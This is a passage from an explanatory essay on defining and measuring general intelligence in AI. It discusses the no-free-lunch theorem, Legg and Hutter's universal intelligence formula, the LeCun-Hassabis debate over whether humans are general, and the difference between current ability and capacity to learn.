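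His argument for being strict is better. Abilities depend on one another, so a weak one can hold back the rest. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, likewise say that the whole system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link". There is some human evidence on this. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could hardly form new lasting memories and needed others to look after him for the rest of his life, yet he still scored above average on intelligence tests. A minimum rule describes his ability to live alone quite well, but it would be strange to conclude that he wasn't intelligent.

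GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and its score of 57 is a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would score. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In October 2025 Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, gave a public model a 50% chance of scoring at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. Todd, who wrote when GPT-5.4 was new, doubted that it would reach 100, and suspected that even 100 would not be enough for AGI because some abilities are hard to test.

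### Every possible task

If we count every possible task equally to avoid arguments about the list, every system comes out equally good. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which Chen and colleagues use to reject universality as a requirement.

Suppose there are only two questions, A and B, each with the answer yes or no. A learner sees the answer to A and has to guess the answer to B. There are four possible functions, or ways of assigning answers to the questions, and the table shows how three strategies do on each.

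| Answer to A | Answer to B | Guess the same as A | Guess the opposite of A | Always guess yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Wrong | Right | Right |
| No | No | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Every strategy is right in two cases out of four, because the two functions that remain after learning the answer to A give opposite answers to B. The same happens with more questions, as long as we count every function equally and test the learner only on questions it hasn't seen. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the general result that, with k possible answers, the expected share of errors is (k − 1)/k, which is one half for yes-or-no questions and nine tenths if the answer is a digit.

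By this measure, Einstein would do no better than a coin toss. An equal average over all functions therefore can't be used to judge who is intelligent, and the theorem doesn't rule out intelligence in people or machines.

The reason is that almost all functions have no pattern to find. Of all possible sequences of 100 yes-or-no answers, fewer than one in a thousand can be encoded in fewer than 90 binary digits. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorem's practical importance depends on which problems we meet. A learner that prefers simple explanations can do well when the data are simple, and much of what people need to learn, from grammar to tides, has patterns.

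### Legg and Hutter's formula

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter found a way to count every computable task without counting them equally. In words, they define intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

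- π is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess. It determines what the agent observes and how much reward it gets.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
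- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ means that we add up the weighted rewards, and Υ(π) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments in E, so Legg and Hutter couldn't have weighted them equally. They chose these weights because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, but then it gives 58, and we would think someone who gave that answer was being perverse.

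The weights break the tie in the example with two questions. Suppose the two functions that give the same answer twice each have a shortest program of two bits, and the other two each have one of three bits. The first two then get a weight of 1/4 each, and the other two get 1/8 each. Guessing the same as A is right for functions with a combined weight of 1/2 out of a total of 3/4, so its weighted success rate is two thirds. Guessing the opposite has a rate of one third, and always guessing yes still has a rate of one half. A learner that expects simple patterns now does better because we have given simple patterns more weight.

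Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one would beat it. Legg and Hutter weren't sure how humans would score, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might do as well or better. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain processes information from the senses.

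If one did, someone who treats humans as a paradigm case would probably say the formula was wrong. Legg and Hutter could answer that our ordinary idea of intelligence is too centred on ourselves. But even if it is, the formula gives almost all its weight to tasks that nobody would pay anyone to do. An environment whose description needs 100 more bits than a coin-guessing game counts for about 10⁻³⁰ times as much, and any office job would need far more than 100 extra bits.

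No program can calculate K for every environment, so researchers can only estimate the score. K also depends on which basic computer, or "reference machine", runs the programs, and Legg and Hutter admit that changing it can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to link intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. Without that justification, the weights are another choice about which tasks matter. Even if these problems were solved, the score would only rank agents, because the formula sets no minimum score for counting as intelligent.

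### Whether humans are general

Yann LeCun thinks the idea of general intelligence is a mistake. He told a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. For example, he said "we suck" at chess because we don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but called human brains "extremely general". He thought it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

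LeCun and three colleagues then set out the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They consider two reasons for calling humans general: an educated adult can do many kinds of task, and people can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. They argue that both reasons are circular, because each defines generality by what humans can do and then presents humans as the prime example of it. Even Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, is in their view good at chess only for a human, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that beats him.

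A standard can come from an example and still be useful. The metre was once defined as the length of a particular metal bar near Paris. It was trivial to say that the bar was a metre long, but people could still learn a table's length by measuring it in metres. If "general" means "as broad as a human", step 1 of the parity argument is true but trivial, and whether a language model is that broad is still a question of fact. The circularity is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks that humans are general in an absolute sense, or who treats our success at human tasks as a sign that we could do any task.

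We can also describe general intelligence without mentioning humans, as competence across many different kinds of task. Humans fit that description much better than Deep Blue does. But some of the circularity remains, because humans decide which tasks count as different kinds. We put poetry and law in separate categories but call everything a bat does with echoes "echolocation", and a bat might divide these tasks differently.

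The Carlsen example shows less than Goldfeder and colleagues want it to. A tall woman is short compared with a giraffe, but we don't say she only seems tall because of human bias. "Good at chess" also depends on a comparison, and Carlsen is good compared with almost anyone he might meet. If Goldfeder and colleagues want "general" to depend on no comparison, they should explain why it differs from "good" and "tall".

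Goldfeder and colleagues also say that people can do, or quickly learn, "a wide range of incredible things". That is roughly what Hassabis means by "general", so banning the word would remove much of the dispute. They expect this reply and say that words matter when they name the goal of a field. If researchers aim only to copy human abilities, they may neglect useful tasks that no human can do. This is a good reason to choose a different research goal, but it doesn't tell us whether language models match the breadth of human abilities.

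### Learning anything that can be computed

Hassabis also made a stronger claim, that a general system could in theory learn "anything computable" given enough time and memory "(and data)". This claim would still be in dispute if nobody used the word "general". He was referring to Turing machines, and he added that human brains and AI foundation models, the large models that chatbots run on, are approximately Turing machines.

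In one sense this is right, since a clerk with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computer program by hand. But carrying out a program someone else wrote is different from learning what to do. The clerk could follow written instructions for translating Finnish without learning Finnish.

Learning from examples is harder because the learner has to find the rule, and some computable functions have no rule shorter than the full list of answers. For example, a machine with 20 switches could show "yes" or "no" for each of the 1,048,576 ways of setting them, with no pattern. Someone who tried a new setting every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about a year to fill in a look-up table of all the answers. With 40 switches, it would take almost 350,000 years, even without stopping to sleep. More memory or time to think wouldn't help them guess the answers for settings they hadn't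 tried.

So Hassabis's claim depends mostly on the words "and data". With every answer supplied and unlimited room to store them, almost anything could learn a finite task. In a related reply, Goldfeder and colleagues say that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing's machines, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but it is also true of every machine anyone could build. Since nearly all the remaining problems have no pattern, the size of that fraction is a poor measure of how much a person can usefully learn.

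Hassabis's claim also makes generality too easy. If being approximately equivalent to a Turing machine were enough, today's models would already be general by his own account. Yet Todd reports that in early 2026 Hassabis thought AGI could arrive in five years, which suggests that he requires something more. Hassabis also accused LeCun of confusing general with universal intelligence, but he defended general intelligence with a claim about everything computable. His remark about chess and the 747 is a better defence because it requires only that people can learn many things evolution never prepared them for. Thousands of people worked on the 747, but each had to learn something that no hunter-gatherer knew.

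### Being able to do a task and being able to learn it

Hassabis was talking about learning, whereas a test like the one proposed on LessWrong measures what a system can already do. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI partly by this difference. A newly qualified lawyer can't fly a helicopter but could probably learn to, and we may care more about her ability to learn than about what she can do today.

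Legg and Hutter raise the same issue when they ask whether a child is as intelligent as an adult. An adult can do more, but a child may learn faster. They argue that solving a hard problem immediately may show experience rather than intelligence. Solving it eventually may need little intelligence, since trying every possible answer often works. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows.

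The no-exceptions rule is more realistic if it tests what someone can learn instead of what they can already do, but it matters whether they must be able to learn any one task or all of them. Suppose a bright school-leaver could learn any one of 100 professions in five years. Learning all 100 would take her 500 years. People who call humans general because they can become doctors or plumbers mean that a person can learn any one of these professions, which may be true with few exceptions. Someone who then demands that a single AI system be a doctor, a plumber and everything else is asking it to learn all of them, which no human can do.

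A language model, by contrast, can already do parts of many professions, but the numbers it learned in training normally stay fixed while people use it. It can learn from text it is given during a session, such as a long set of instructions, but it loses what it learned when the session ends unless other software saves notes for it. That is why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. A model's developer can train it further, and every copy can then have the new skill, which no human school can match. Whether the model meets a definition of intelligence based on learning depends partly on whether this further training counts as the model learning or as the developer making a new model.

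ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence about how quickly models learn within a session. It puts a system in an unfamiliar game without instructions, and the system has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. On 96% of levels it took fewer actions than the median person. The organisers warn that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't adapt to new tasks at all.

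The gap between the two scores raises a question about what we are testing. Making Astra discard its reasoning after every step seems a little like taking away a person's notebook, or perhaps part of their memory. A reader of Todd's post points out that human ability also depends on tools, since a mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without. If we let people use notebooks, it seems fair to let a model keep its notes, as long as we say we are judging the model together with the software that stores them.

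Goldfeder and colleagues think that measuring the speed of learning avoids the need for an endless checklist of skills. They propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at anything people do and learn useful tasks that people can't do. But a system learns some things faster than others. A model might take minutes to master a new puzzle that a person struggles with, but after a month still not know a colleague's habits, which the person might learn without trying. Giving either of them a single speed would require deciding which tasks to include and whether to use the slowest time, the average time or the number of tasks learned within a time limit. A rule that required mastering every task within a week would again exclude every human.
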